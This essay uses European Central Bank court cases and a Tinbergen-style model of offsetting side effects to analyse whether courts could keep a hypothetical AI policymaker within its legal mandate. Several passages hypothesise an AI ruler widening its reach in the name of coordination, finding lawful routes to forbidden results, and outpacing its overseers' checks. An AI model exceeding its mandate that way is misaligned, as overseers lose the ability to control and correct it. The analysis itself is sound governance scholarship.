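# Whether courts can hold an AI ruler to its mandate when its actions have side effects everywhere

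## What a mandate is and why central banks are the comparison

A mandate is the task, and sometimes the list of tools, that a law gives to a public body. Parliaments write mandates for agencies and regulators, and groups of states write them by treaty for the institutions they share. Lawyers call this grant of power conferral. A body with conferred powers needs a legal basis for everything it does, unlike a private person, who may do anything the law does not forbid. An act without a legal basis is ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"), and a court can annul it even if its effects were good.

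Courts have had to apply this rule to central banks, whose decisions affect public debt, house prices and savings as well as the inflation rate they aim to control. It is unclear whether courts could apply it to an AI system that made public policy. No government appears to have given an AI system that authority yet, so the argument has to rely on an analogy with institutions staffed by people.

### How a law confers power, and what a court can check

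The European Central Bank (ECB) runs monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. Its mandate contains a goal and a set of tools. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük (2021), in *Consistency and Coherence in Adjudicating the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy*, explain that the EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over monetary policy for the euro countries and leave economic policy to the member states. The treaties make price stability the primary objective of monetary policy but do not otherwise describe what monetary policy involves. The mandate allows the ECB to buy and sell securities in the markets and to lend against "adequate collateral", meaning assets it can keep if the borrower fails to repay. The text does not define "adequate", as van 't Klooster (2025) points out in *Central Banks*, and the bank's Governing Council can adopt other methods by a two-thirds vote.

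Under American law, Congress must give any agency it empowers an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major significance (Caputo 2025, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*). The principle can still be loose. The Federal Reserve's statute, for example, lists maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as goals, but has no rule for when they conflict.

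Van 't Klooster describes several steps between text of this kind and an actual interest rate decision. The legislature writes the general goal, and somebody then has to turn it into a number. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 percent inflation target, while the British Treasury sets the Bank of England's. The bank picks a strategy, including which market rate it will try to steer. A committee decides the level, and the bank's traders carry out the decision. The bank itself does nearly everything after the legislature sets the goal. So a judge who wants to know whether the bank has strayed has a very short text to compare its conduct with, and most of the detail that might help comes from the bank.

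Scope review checks whether an act falls inside the mandate. When the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015, challengers argued that this was economic policy, which belonged to the member states. The EU's highest court and Germany's constitutional court gave different answers. Courts are much warier of reviewing the merits, such as whether the ECB bought too many bonds or bought them too late. Caputo notes that American judges can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even where they cannot judge whether its decision was correct.

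Whether an act exceeds a mandate (is ultra vires) is a separate question from whether it violates anyone's rights, since either can happen without the other. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores the risk of reoffending, to help sentence him. The state's supreme court allowed the program but required warnings to judges about its opacity and limitations (Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*).

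Scope and merits are harder to separate than they appear in these examples. If the mandate consists mainly of a goal, a judge who asks whether a measure pursues that goal will soon ask whether the measure is a sensible way to pursue it.

Scope review also needs a justiciable question, meaning one that a court can decide using standards it is able to apply. Before the euro, the mandate of Germany's Bundesbank spelled out in meticulous detail which assets it could trade, and a judge could have checked any purchase against that list. "Adequate collateral" is much harder for a judge to apply. A mandate to promote the public good would give a judge almost no standard to apply, since nearly any act could be presented as promoting it.

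### The case for central banks as a model

In most countries a committee of unelected officials controls the issue of public money. They serve long, fixed terms, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct. Van 't Klooster counts at least 78 national constitutions that refer to the central bank's status. One usual reason for delegating the decision is that a government may want low inflation in the long run but still prefer low interest rates before an election. Its promise of low inflation is more believable if it leaves the decision to people who don't face election. The other reason is that legislators have many other responsibilities, and few of them know much about monetary policy.

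People who think about AI with public power compare it to central banks because an AI system would be unelected, may well know more about its subject than anyone checking it, and would presumably have a stated goal from its designers. Rost considers central banks the most developed institutional model for delegating authority to a body more expert than its overseers. Caputo extends the comparison to administrative agencies in general, because legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that understand their field better than the supervisors do and that may drift from the purpose the legislature gave them. Researchers worry about the same two problems in AI systems, and call the second one misalignment.

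Rost describes three kinds of check on central banks. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. Each check can make up for weakness in another, so a bank whose reasoning is obscure still has to face a committee with staff economists. Rost argues that the checks would fail together with an AI system far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. He adds that replacing personnel has no analogue when the decision-maker is not a person. That seems too strong, because a government that still controls the system could retire one model and install another, perhaps with less trouble than it takes to remove a governor, although keeping that control is the difficult part.

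A more basic doubt about the model is whether central banking is as technical as the simple justification for independence assumes. On that justification, elected politicians choose who gains and who loses, and officials only find the most efficient means. Van 't Klooster rejects this picture. Facts set out by the former central banker Paul Tucker also count against it in part, although he is a prominent defender of delegation within clear limits. Tucker (2020) writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that the power to create money is always latently a power of taxation, because surprise inflation shifts wealth between people and between generations. A central bank that lends in emergencies can end up picking winners and losers, and its choice of collateral affects who gets credit.

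Monetary policy has side effects outside its own area, so central banks are a poor example of clean delegation. Those side effects also make them a better test of whether courts can hold an AI ruler to its mandate. If monetary policy had none, the courts' experience with it would have little bearing on an AI whose actions affect everything else.

Tucker argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that the judiciary cannot cure a democratic deficit that arises because voters cannot remove unelected governors. Scope review can establish that a body has kept to its powers, but it is for the legislature to decide whether the body should have had them.

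### What would count as an AI policymaker

An AI policymaker is an AI system with public authority to make policy decisions itself. An AI ruler is an AI policymaker whose authority is broad. A system that drafts every interest rate decision and persuades the committee every time is still an adviser, because the committee has the legal authority to decide.

Rost describes a system far more capable than any human institution across many areas of government. A constitution limits it to a stated domain, such as verifying compliance with treaties, and leaves every other power with national and local bodies. Human institutions can override, suspend or dissolve it, and they must reauthorise it periodically. An AI policymaker does not need to be nearly as capable as this. A modest program that set one interest rate under a statute, with no human decision in between, would qualify.

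Present uses of AI in government fall short of even that. Algorithmic systems now allocate welfare and determine legal status, and *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) regards these as acts of rule. They surely are for the person refused a benefit, but a system that applies eligibility rules to claimants has no authority to decide what the rules should be. *Old Laws for New Machines* (Bossone, 2026) describes monetary analysis as another established use, but the analysis informs people who then decide.

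The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised in April 2026 to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI (systems that carry out series of actions on their own) within two years. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in November, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. A more cautious law followed in December. It does not allow AI systems to take over the decision-making powers of government authorities, and it requires human review of the decisions they generate, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Albania's government even presented an AI system called Diella as a minister, but the country's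 Constitutional Court held in October 2026 that the use of AI cannot create or transfer public powers, according to Albanian Daily News's *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026).

### How an interest rate reaches the price of bread

A central bank fully controls the rate at which it lends to banks, because it has a monopoly on issuing the money, but it influences shop prices only indirectly. According to the ECB's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy*, a rise in that rate passes directly into money-market rates and from there into what banks charge borrowers and pay savers. Firms and households then put off investments and purchases that they would have made on credit. More expensive mortgages reduce demand for housing, so house prices fall, and share prices tend to fall too. Households that feel poorer spend less, as the Austrian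 central bank (OeNB) explains in *How monetary policy works*. When demand is weaker, firms have less room to raise prices and workers have less room to push for higher wages. Buying bonds usually has the opposite effect. The central bank pays cash for bonds, which raises their price and so lowers their yield, the return an investor gets from holding them. The sellers now have cash to lend or invest, and borrowing becomes cheaper, including for the governments that issued the bonds. All this takes a long and variable time, and the ECB acknowledges that the precise effect is difficult to predict.

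A side effect is an effect on a policy area outside the mandate, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The fall in house prices is a side effect because housing policy is not the central bank's job. It is also one way the rate rise lowers inflation. If the central bank shielded the housing market, rate rises would lower inflation less, and the bank would probably have to raise rates further, causing more damage elsewhere.

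The effects are uneven. Low interest rates favour borrowers over savers. Savings rates vary a good deal across the euro area, and Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük connect this with the very different reception of the ECB's bond purchases in different countries. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's bond buying raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 and that of the richest tenth by £350,000 on average. A price stability mandate gives a court no standard for judging whether that gap is too large.

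### Two views of what follows for AI

One view is that courts could handle the overlap between an AI ruler's mandate and other areas of policy, as they did for central banks. Monetary policy never had a clear boundary, but judges still found ways to decide cases about it. Caputo makes the general argument, which he calls preliminary, that careful, limited delegation, with duties to give reasons and keep a record, lets overseers supervise a body they do not fully understand. Even Rost, who is pessimistic about much else, considers keeping an AI system within its scope a hard problem of institutional design that might have a solution, and suggests justiciable boundaries with independent review as a possible one.

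The opposing view is that a capable AI's actions would touch every policy area, so no area would fall outside its mandate. Suppose a legislature tells an AI ruler to keep prices stable and lets it choose the means. Housing supply, wage bargaining and energy imports all affect inflation. A system that understood these connections well could claim that acting on any of them was part of its job, and it might be right. According to Rost, complex problems are hard to divide into jurisdictions, and an agent that can see how they depend on each other has an incentive to widen its reach in the name of coordination. Legislatures impressed by its results may give it more authority, and in a crisis they may approve after the fact actions it had no power to take. He also observes that judicial review depends on a court being able to tell when a body has exceeded its authority.

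Wide effects alone don't establish the no-outside view. A central bank's decisions affect mortgages, pensions and the cost of government debt, so if wide effects ruled out a mandate, central banks would not have one either. The stronger worry is that a central bank has a fairly short list of things it can do, most of them in financial markets, while an AI ruler with a goal and no such list would need its limits to come from somewhere else. People who trust the precedent therefore have to show that judges relied on something other than the short list, and that it would also apply to an AI.

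## How two courts treated the side effects of ECB bond purchases

The ECB's short list of tools mattered to the judges who reviewed its bond purchases, but it settled only part of each case. The list included buying bonds. The challengers complained that the purchases also made it cheaper for governments to borrow, and a list of tools does not show whether a central bank may do that.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court), which has the final word on the meaning of EU law, developed its approach to side effects in three cases between 2012 and 2018. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (the German Constitutional Court), which reviews whether EU acts exceed the powers Germany transferred, rejected that approach in 2020.

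### Pringle and the origin of the indirect-effects rule

The earliest case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland*, concerned the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) rather than the ECB's own conduct. The euro countries were setting up this fund in 2012 to lend to member governments in financial trouble. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, argued among other things that the fund would intrude on monetary policy, where only the Union may act. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. The full court upheld the fund in November 2012, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-370/12, Pringle*.

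Because the treaties do not define monetary policy, the judges needed another way to distinguish it from economic policy. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük trace two tests to this judgment. The objective test classifies an act by its goal, and the instrument test classifies it by the tool it uses. The ESM's goal was to keep the euro area financially stable, and its tool was lending to governments, so it was economic policy on both tests. A more stable euro area might well have more stable prices too, but the judges held that this indirect effect could not by itself turn economic policy into monetary policy.

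The indirect-effects rule first protected national governments, by allowing their rescue fund to influence prices without encroaching on the Union's powers. Three years later the EU Court used the rule to defend the ECB's bond-purchase programme against the objection that it affected economic policy, which is mainly the responsibility of national governments.

### Gauweiler and a promise to buy bonds

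In the summer of 2012 investors doubted that some governments could repay their debts, or that the euro would survive, and they demanded interest rates high enough to bring about what they feared. In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Peter Gauweiler and Others v Deutscher Bundestag* (2015), the ECB would buy bonds of countries that had entered a European Stability Mechanism (ESM) programme and were keeping to its conditions, mostly bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no advance limit on the amount, and it would withdraw the money created by the purchases from the banking system. The announcement alone calmed the markets. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük report that by 2021 the ECB had bought no bonds under OMT.

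German challengers, including a group with more than 11,000 signatories, argued that OMT's true objective was to save the euro, and that this was a matter for governments. OMT looked vulnerable to the charge because it would help only selected countries, and only while they followed an economic reform programme. The German Constitutional Court raised both points when it sent the case to the EU Court, the first time it had asked that court for a ruling. It added that an independent central bank's mandate must have strict limits, which judges must be able to review in full.

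The EU Court upheld OMT in June 2015. The ECB had said OMT was meant to repair monetary policy transmission, the chain through which its interest rates reach borrowers, and to keep a single monetary policy for the whole euro area. The court found that these goals were monetary, that buying bonds from investors was one of the ECB's listed tools, and that OMT's steadying effect on the euro area's finances was indirect. The German Constitutional Court accepted the ruling in 2016 but recorded "serious objections".

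### Weiss, paragraph by paragraph

By early 2015 inflation was far below the ECB's target of just under 2 percent, and the ECB could hardly cut interest rates further. It therefore turned to a different kind of measure, the public sector purchase programme (PSPP), under which it bought the bonds of almost all euro governments, roughly in proportion to each country's share in its capital. Together with two smaller programmes, the purchases came to €60 billion a month, according to the ECB decision quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018). By May 2017 the PSPP had reached about €1.5 trillion, according to the court's press release on the case, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds on secondary* (2018).

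The EU Court again upheld the programme. *Similar, Therefore Different*, a commentary on the judgment, finds that it largely reused the legal tests of the earlier ruling. The objective was to raise inflation to the target, and the instrument was on the list of permitted instruments. But paragraphs 59 to 67 of Weiss contain the EU Court's fullest argument about side effects.

The judges began by accepting, as nobody disputed, that the PSPP could affect commercial banks' balance sheets and the terms on which governments borrowed, and that a government might seek the same effects through economic policy (paragraph 59). But they said the treaties' drafters had not intended an absolute separation between monetary and economic policy (60), and cited as evidence the ECB's secondary duty to support the Union's general economic policies. They then restated the rule from Pringle and Gauweiler that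 a monetary measure does not become an economic one solely because it has indirect effects that economic policy might also pursue (61).

The German Constitutional Court had proposed limiting that rule so that an effect would not count as indirect if the central bank could definitely foresee it and knowingly accepted it. The EU Court disagreed (62). The effects in Pringle and Gauweiler had also been foreseeable from the start, so the institutions behind those measures must have knowingly accepted them, and the court had still classified them as indirect (63).

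The reason was that monetary policy always moves interest rates and banks' funding terms, which necessarily affects what governments pay to finance their deficits (64). It reaches prices through credit, investment, spending and saving (65). To move inflation, a central bank therefore has to affect the real economy, sometimes in ways a government might want for its own purposes (66). If it could never take a measure whose side effects it foresaw and accepted, it could not use the tools the treaties gave it. In a crisis with a risk of falling prices, such a ban might be an "insurmountable obstacle" to its task (67).

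This argument succeeds against a ban on foreseeable side effects. A competent central bank knows how its decisions affect mortgages and public debt, so such a ban would leave only incompetent ones free to act. The result would be even odder for an AI policymaker, because the better it understood the economy, the more side effects it would foresee and the less it could lawfully do.

But the argument contains no quantities. It works just as well for purchases of €600 billion a month as for €60 billion, and it would cover a programme that raised inflation only slightly while transforming public finances. In Weiss, the EU Court considered size only after finding that the ECB had the power to make the purchases. It then used proportionality, the legal test of whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive in its disadvantages, to check how the ECB had exercised that power.

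The EU Court of Justice reviewed the purchases lightly. On suitability, it found no "manifest error of assessment" in the ECB's view that they would help raise inflation. On necessity, it noted that interest rates were already at their lower bound, that the ECB had been buying private assets for months, and that a smaller or shorter programme did not appear able to work as well or as quickly. On costs, it accepted that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, but it examined only the risk that the central banks would lose money on the bonds, and did not consider the effects on savers or tenants. *An Assessment of the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* (Nicolaides, 2020) defends the outcome but accepts that the court looked at harm to the central banks themselves and left out harm to economic policy.

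### The German court's answer

On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow the EU Court's ruling in *Weiss* (Freshfields, *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, 2020). The majority held that the ECB had exceeded its mandate, and that the EU Court had exceeded its own by approving the programme with reasoning that was "simply not comprehensible" (German Federal Constitutional Court, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020*, 2020). As a result, the majority held, this part of the EU Court's ruling did not bind anyone in Germany.

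The disagreement went back to the questions the German judges sent to the EU Court in 2017. The judges had proposed a more careful test than a ban on foreseeable effects. An effect would be indirect only if it depended on further measures after the ECB's act and was not certain to follow. An economic effect would stop being indirect if the ECB intended or knowingly accepted it and it was at least comparable in weight to the monetary goal. In Weiss, the EU Court addressed the part about knowledge but not the comparison of weight. The proposal depended on that comparison, because every competent central bank knowingly accepts its side effects and knowledge therefore can't distinguish one programme from another.

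In 2020 the German Constitutional Court made weighing the purchases' side effects against their monetary aim part of the proportionality test, and used that test to decide where the ECB's mandate ends. Its main argument was that a body with conferred powers may not extend them itself. Under the EU Court's method, however, the ECB states its own objective, and the judges accept it and check only for manifest errors in how the ECB pursued it. The German judges concluded that this let the ECB determine the scope of its own powers. A central bank could describe a rescue of governments as a fight against low inflation, and the EU Court would have had no way to detect this. The EU Court had not discussed evidence that some countries gained more than others, or studies that failed to find the claimed effect on inflation.

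In the German judges' view, the ECB's independence made this worse. Voters have little control over an independent central bank, so classifying a measure as monetary policy also takes it away from the people they do control. The judges held that the ECB is independent in how it uses its powers, but not in deciding how far those powers go. They added that a vague and generous mandate might endanger the bank's independence, because interested parties would press it to use the extra room. *Monetary policy of the European Central Bank* points out that the PSPP also made the ECB the largest creditor of the euro countries, which weakened the governments that might otherwise have held it to account.

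The judgment lists the effects that the ECB should have considered. Governments could borrow more cheaply and might put off reforms or budget repairs. Commercial banks improved their credit ratings by selling large quantities of government bonds, some of them risky, to the central banks. Savers and people who relied on private pensions faced losses. House prices rose, sometimes sharply in big cities, and firms that were no longer viable stayed in business on cheap credit. The more bonds the ECB held, the harder it would be to stop buying without endangering the currency union. The court reasoned that these effects grow with the size and length of a programme, so the duty to weigh them must also become stricter.

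The German judges held that the ECB had violated proportionality because neither its decisions nor its public statements showed that it had weighed the PSPP's economic effects against its monetary goal. Without that record, they could not tell whether the programme was within the ECB's mandate. They accepted the programme's objective and its suitability for achieving it, and they did not find that it did more harm than good. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision showing that the effects were not disproportionate, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the ruling, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

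The judges also accused the EU Court of making an exception for the ECB, because in most other fields it does look at effects. A rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still be unlawful discrimination because of whom it hurts in practice. A national regulation can count as an import restriction if it has the same effect as one. Even in disputes over the Union's own powers, the EU Court has examined what a law does to the internal market before deciding whether the Union could pass it. The EU Court did not explain in Weiss why monetary policy should be different.

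### Whether "indirect" has a usable meaning

Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük are more sympathetic to the EU Court, but they show that it used its central term, "indirect", strangely. When a commercial bank sells a bond to the ECB, its balance sheet changes at once, since it now holds cash in place of the bond. The EU Court treated this immediate effect as indirect. The effect on inflation, which certainly belongs to monetary policy, comes only after banks, firms and households have changed what they do.

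To decide whether an effect is "indirect", Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük suggest asking whether it is a necessary part of the way a monetary decision reaches the economy. If it is, the effect belongs to monetary policy even though it is also economic. They reject reading "indirect" as shorthand for any effect other than those on price stability and on the unity of monetary policy, because that would make the word useless. Any measure with a monetary goal and some influence on prices would pass, and many economic policies influence prices.

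On that reading, the PSPP passes. The purchases gave banks cash and lowered their funding costs, which is a normal step in how a central bank's decisions affect shop prices. Cheaper borrowing for governments was an indirect consequence. OMT fails because its direct and intended effect was to end a funding crisis that threatened governments and banks. An ESM loan does much the same, and in Pringle the EU Court had classed ESM loans as economic policy. The ECB's interest rates began to work properly again because the crisis was over, so the monetary benefit was indirect.

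Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük think a consistent test would condemn OMT and tolerate the PSPP. The German Constitutional Court did the reverse, and the EU Court approved both programmes.

Their version is clearer than anything in the judgments, but it depends on how someone describes the chain of causes. The ECB's purchases raise the price of existing government bonds, and the government then gets a better price for the next bond it sells. That chain is hardly longer than the one from the purchases to a bank's lending rate, so it is not obvious why only the government's gain should count as indirect. OMT could also be described as unblocking a few bond markets so that the ECB's rates could reach borrowers there, which is roughly how the ECB described it. A judge using this test would need an account of how the policy works that did not come from the body under review. For central banking, textbooks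 and decades of outside research can supply one. If an AI policymaker found a new way to lower inflation, it might be the only source for that account.

Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük have a good answer to the charge that the EU Court ignored effects. Paragraph 67 of Weiss refers to "effects", which the German judges took to mean effects of every kind. In context, the word covers only indirect effects, so a direct economic effect could still take a measure outside the mandate. The two courts were also partly addressing different proposals. The EU Court rejected the idea that foreseeable effects should disqualify a measure, saying this would make monetary policy impossible. The German court wanted foreseeable effects weighed, which need not disqualify a measure. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük also find it hard to see how the German court could call the method "tenable" in 2016 and arbitrary four years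 later.

The German judges still had reason to be suspicious, because in both ECB cases the EU Court found every economic effect that it examined to be indirect. If buying €1.5 trillion in government bonds has no direct effect on government finances in the legal sense, it is hard to imagine a programme that would.

### Whether weighing can mark a boundary

Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük object that weighing side effects makes the scope of the ECB's mandate vary with the economy. Suppose the ECB makes the same purchase twice, under the same treaty and for the same reason, but the second time households keep more of their wealth in savings accounts and less in shares, so low interest rates hurt them more. On the German test, the second purchase could fall outside the mandate because households had changed how they save. The ECB would therefore have to study how people were saving before it knew what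 its powers were.

Some legal powers depend on circumstances, such as a government's emergency powers, which last only as long as the emergency. The laws granting such powers usually specify the condition, and an official can check whether it holds. The German test includes no such condition. Even an ordinary interest rate decision has large effects on savers and borrowers, so anyone who disliked a decision could argue that the ECB had given some effect too little weight.

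The effects to be weighed also have no common measure. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük point out that the ECB would have to quantify each effect with models whose results depend on their assumptions, and then weigh, say, a lower risk of deflation against higher house prices. Nicolaides argues that economics offers no common measure for this, and that the German judges neither supplied one nor indicated what result they would have accepted. He adds that someone always loses when interest rates move, whether up or down, so objecting that monetary policy harms some people amounts to objecting that it has effects.

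Nicolaides has two further objections to using proportionality to set the limits of the ECB's powers. The first is that an institution either has a power or lacks it, so if buying bonds is economic policy, the ECB may not do even a little of it, however proportionate. The second, more serious objection is that the German test accepts a large economic effect if the monetary benefit is large enough, so the most effective programmes would be allowed to interfere most with economic policy, which is left to governments.

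The other concerns the treaty's ranking of goals. Under Article 127(1) the ECB must support the Union's economic policies, but only "without prejudice to the objective of price stability". If the ECB had weighed the side effects, decided that savers were suffering too much, and bought fewer bonds than it needed to reach its inflation target, it would have put economic policy ahead of price stability, which the treaty forbids. Nicolaides concludes that the ECB could have satisfied the German court only by breaking the rule that defines its mandate.

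The best reply for the German court starts from the discretion that Article 127(1) leaves the ECB. The treaty puts price stability first but sets no number or deadline for it. The ECB itself chose to aim for inflation of just under 2 percent "over the medium term", and it chose which assets to buy and how fast. A bank with that much freedom can often reduce the harm to savers or house buyers without giving up its goal, for instance by changing the mix of its purchases. Nicolaides comes close to conceding this when he suggests that the German court could have told the ECB to prefer, among the measures that achieve price stability, the one with the smallest impact on economic policy. A court applying that rule would not have to weigh inflation against house prices, because it would compare side effects only among measures that achieve price stability.

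Nicolaides's point that a power is either present or absent is also weaker than it looks, because it would be decisive only if judges could find the limit of the power without examining effects. In these cases the objective was whatever the ECB announced and the tool served both monetary and economic policy, so effects were the main evidence left. Effects can also be evidence of purpose. If a programme has a tiny effect on inflation and a huge one on public debt, there is reason to ask what it is for, whatever its stated aim. Nicolaides himself found in older cases that the EU Court's definition of proportionality used to require that a measure's disadvantages not be disproportionate to its aims. The definition in Weiss omits that requirement. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük likewise accept that the EU Court is stricter with national governments than with EU institutions, and they read the German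 judgment mainly as a protest against this double standard.

The reply works if the German court was asking the ECB to consider the side effects of its purchases and explain its decision. Much of the judgment supports that reading. The judges said the ECB could not ignore a concern such as rising house prices, but that it was not for them to decide exactly how much weight the concern deserved. Courts often enforce duties of this kind. But a duty to give reasons is a weak limit, since a well-staffed bank can write a good explanation for almost anything, and the German parliament was satisfied with the ECB's documents within the three months. *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a German lawyer's critique, adds that the judges never discussed whether EU law requires a decision's statement of reasons to include such a complete weighing.

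Other passages go further and make the ECB's powers depend on the effects not being disproportionate. A judge who enforced that would have to decide how much harm to savers is too much, and would face the objections about measurement and ranking. The German court never had to choose between requiring the ECB to weigh the effects and judging the result, because it found no weighing at all. An AI policymaker could produce a thorough account of every side effect within minutes of a request, and the court would then have to decide whether the balance was acceptable.

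### What made the overlap tolerable

The judgments led some scholars to give up on drawing a legal line between monetary and economic policy. In a thesis on the subject, Salles reports that writers have called any such distinction either "doomed to failure" or "arbitrary". Yet the courts decided the cases, and three features of the ECB's legal position gave them a basis for doing so.

The ECB's goal of price stability outranks its other goals, so the EU Court could ask a narrow question, whether the purchases aimed at price stability, and treat everything else as secondary. Had the ECB been free to pursue employment, cheap housing and sound public finances on equal terms, hardly any effect would have been a side effect, and the objective test would have excluded nothing. A legislature could just as easily write a ranked goal into an AI policymaker's mandate, but it is harder to know whether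 the system is pursuing that goal. The EU Court largely accepted the ECB's own account of its purpose. That was generous treatment of a human institution with published debates and a familiar profession behind it, and it would be reckless to trust a machine's account in the same way.

The ECB's tools are also few. Nicolaides observes that the treaties separate the instruments of monetary and economic policy but never require their effects to be separate. The ECB can buy bonds and change interest rates, which affects public debt, but it cannot tax. Checking that the ECB had used a permitted tool was the easiest step in the EU Court's reasoning, because a bond purchase is easy to identify. The limited set of tools did little to restrain scale, however, since the power to buy bonds covered both a promise that the ECB never had to act on and a programme that passed €2 trillion.

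A program that only set an interest rate would have an even shorter list of permitted instruments than the ECB's. An AI ruler with a goal and a free choice of means would have no such list. If its legislature gave it a long one, including taxes, building permits and wage rules, courts could still apply the instrument test easily, but almost everything the ruler did would pass.

The third support is a separate ban on the side effect that most worried the treaty's drafters. Article 123 prohibits the ECB from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. Buying the same bonds from investors a day later could have nearly the same result, so the EU Court extended the ban to purchases with an equivalent effect and checked for safeguards against them. In Weiss, it noted that the central banks waited after each new issue before buying, did not reveal how much of a given country's debt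 they planned to buy, and could hold no more than a third of any government's bonds. As Nicolaides explains, investors therefore knew that some of them would be left holding the bonds, and had reason to pay only what they thought the bonds were worth.

The two courts reached the same result on this question. The German Constitutional Court complained that the EU Court had examined the safeguards too casually, and thought some of them might not work well, but it found no manifest breach. It gave particular weight to the one-third limit and to the rule that spread purchases across countries in proportion to their shares in the ECB's capital. The judges disagreed about how to treat house prices and pensions, but they could agree here because this side effect had its own rule, which had led to figures that a court could check.

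Legislators could write similar bans for an AI policymaker if they knew which side effects to fear. The treaty's drafters could draw on a long history of governments printing money to pay their debts, but no such history exists for AI policymakers. A system with broad powers would need a ban for each neighbouring area where it could do serious damage. It might also find lawful routes to a forbidden result more readily than the ECB did, so judges would have to keep extending the bans, as the EU Court extended Article 123.

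The purchases influenced public finances, but they also left governments' own powers intact. Nicolaides notes that the EU's deficit limits still applied and that the institutions enforcing them kept their full authority. An AI ruler that could also tax, build houses and set wages would leave fewer areas under anyone else's control. A court reviewing it would find that nearly every act used a permitted tool, so it would have to rely mostly on testing each act's objective. On that test, the EU Court had accepted the ECB's own account of its aims.

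## Whether every effective action must cross a mandate line

A sceptic who doubts the instrument test can go further and argue that in a connected economy, any action that achieves much will affect more than one area of policy. An AI ruler would then have to exceed its mandate to fulfil it, and neither stricter judges nor better drafting would help. Whether this is right depends largely on how many tools the system has and what each one affects, as a small model can show.

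### Tinbergen's rule

In the early 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government needs as many independent tools as it has targets if it is to reach them all at once. A government that wants both a certain inflation rate and a certain level of employment generally can't get them by moving one interest rate. Each setting of the rate produces one pair of results, and the pair the government wants is probably not among them. In *Econometrica*, Tinbergen stated the condition as having as many equations as unknowns, where the unknowns are the settings of the tools plus any economic quantities that are not targets.

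A simple version of this is y = Bu. Here u lists how much of each tool the system uses, y lists the resulting change in each policy area, and B is a grid with a row for each area and a column for each tool. Each number in the grid is the change in one area from one unit of one tool. All the numbers below, including those for bond purchases, are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI policymaker has a mandate to raise inflation that is too low, and can only buy bonds. Each unit of purchases raises inflation by 0.5, raises house prices by 2 and lowers the interest the government pays on its debt by 1. Raising inflation by 1 therefore takes 2 units, which also raise house prices by 4 and lower public interest costs by 2. Smaller purchases reduce the side effects and the rise in inflation in the same proportion, so a policymaker with one tool of this kind cannot act effectively without affecting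 things outside its mandate.

Better forecasting would not help, because a system that knew every number in B could predict the +4 but not avoid it. The ECB was in roughly this position when it bought government bonds, and the EU Court's indirect-effects rule allowed it to go ahead.

### Cancelling the side effects

The system could also have two more tools. The first is mortgage limits, which cap how much people may borrow to buy a home. The second is a fiscal measure, which could be a switch to longer-term government bonds that pay a higher rate.

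| Change in | One unit of bond purchases | One unit of mortgage limits | One unit of the fiscal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| House prices | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Public interest costs | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Each unit of purchases raises house prices by 2, so the system needs 2 units of mortgage limits to cancel the rise. Each unit of purchases also lowers public interest costs by 1, which the system cancels with 1 unit of the fiscal measure. The bundle raises inflation by 0.3, because the purchases add 0.5 and the mortgage limits subtract 0.2. Raising inflation by 1 takes 3.33 bundles.

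| Change in | From 3.33 units of purchases | From 6.67 units of mortgage limits | From 3.33 units of the fiscal measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +1.67 | −0.67 | 0 | +1 |
| House prices | +6.67 | −6.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Public interest costs | −3.33 | 0 | +3.33 | 0 |

This is offsetting, which means cancelling a side effect by taking a further action in the area affected. A judge who applied only the effects test would find nothing wrong with the package, because inflation rises by 1 and nothing else changes, but under the instrument test would find a monetary authority running housing policy and part of fiscal policy. The system also buys two thirds more bonds than it did when it ignored the side effects.

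A more capable system can erase its side effects only by governing more areas, unless it finds a tool with narrower effects. A ban on side effects makes every protected area another target, with change to be held at zero, and Tinbergen's rule applies to those targets too. Tinbergen (1959) observed that the range of a policy's aims influences the range of means it needs, and put complete laissez-faire at one end of the scale and a fully regulated war economy at the other. A legislature that ordered an AI ruler to leave everything outside its mandate unchanged would push it towards the war economy end of that scale. Impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an AI agent changes the world beyond its task, could have the same result if they counted only net change.

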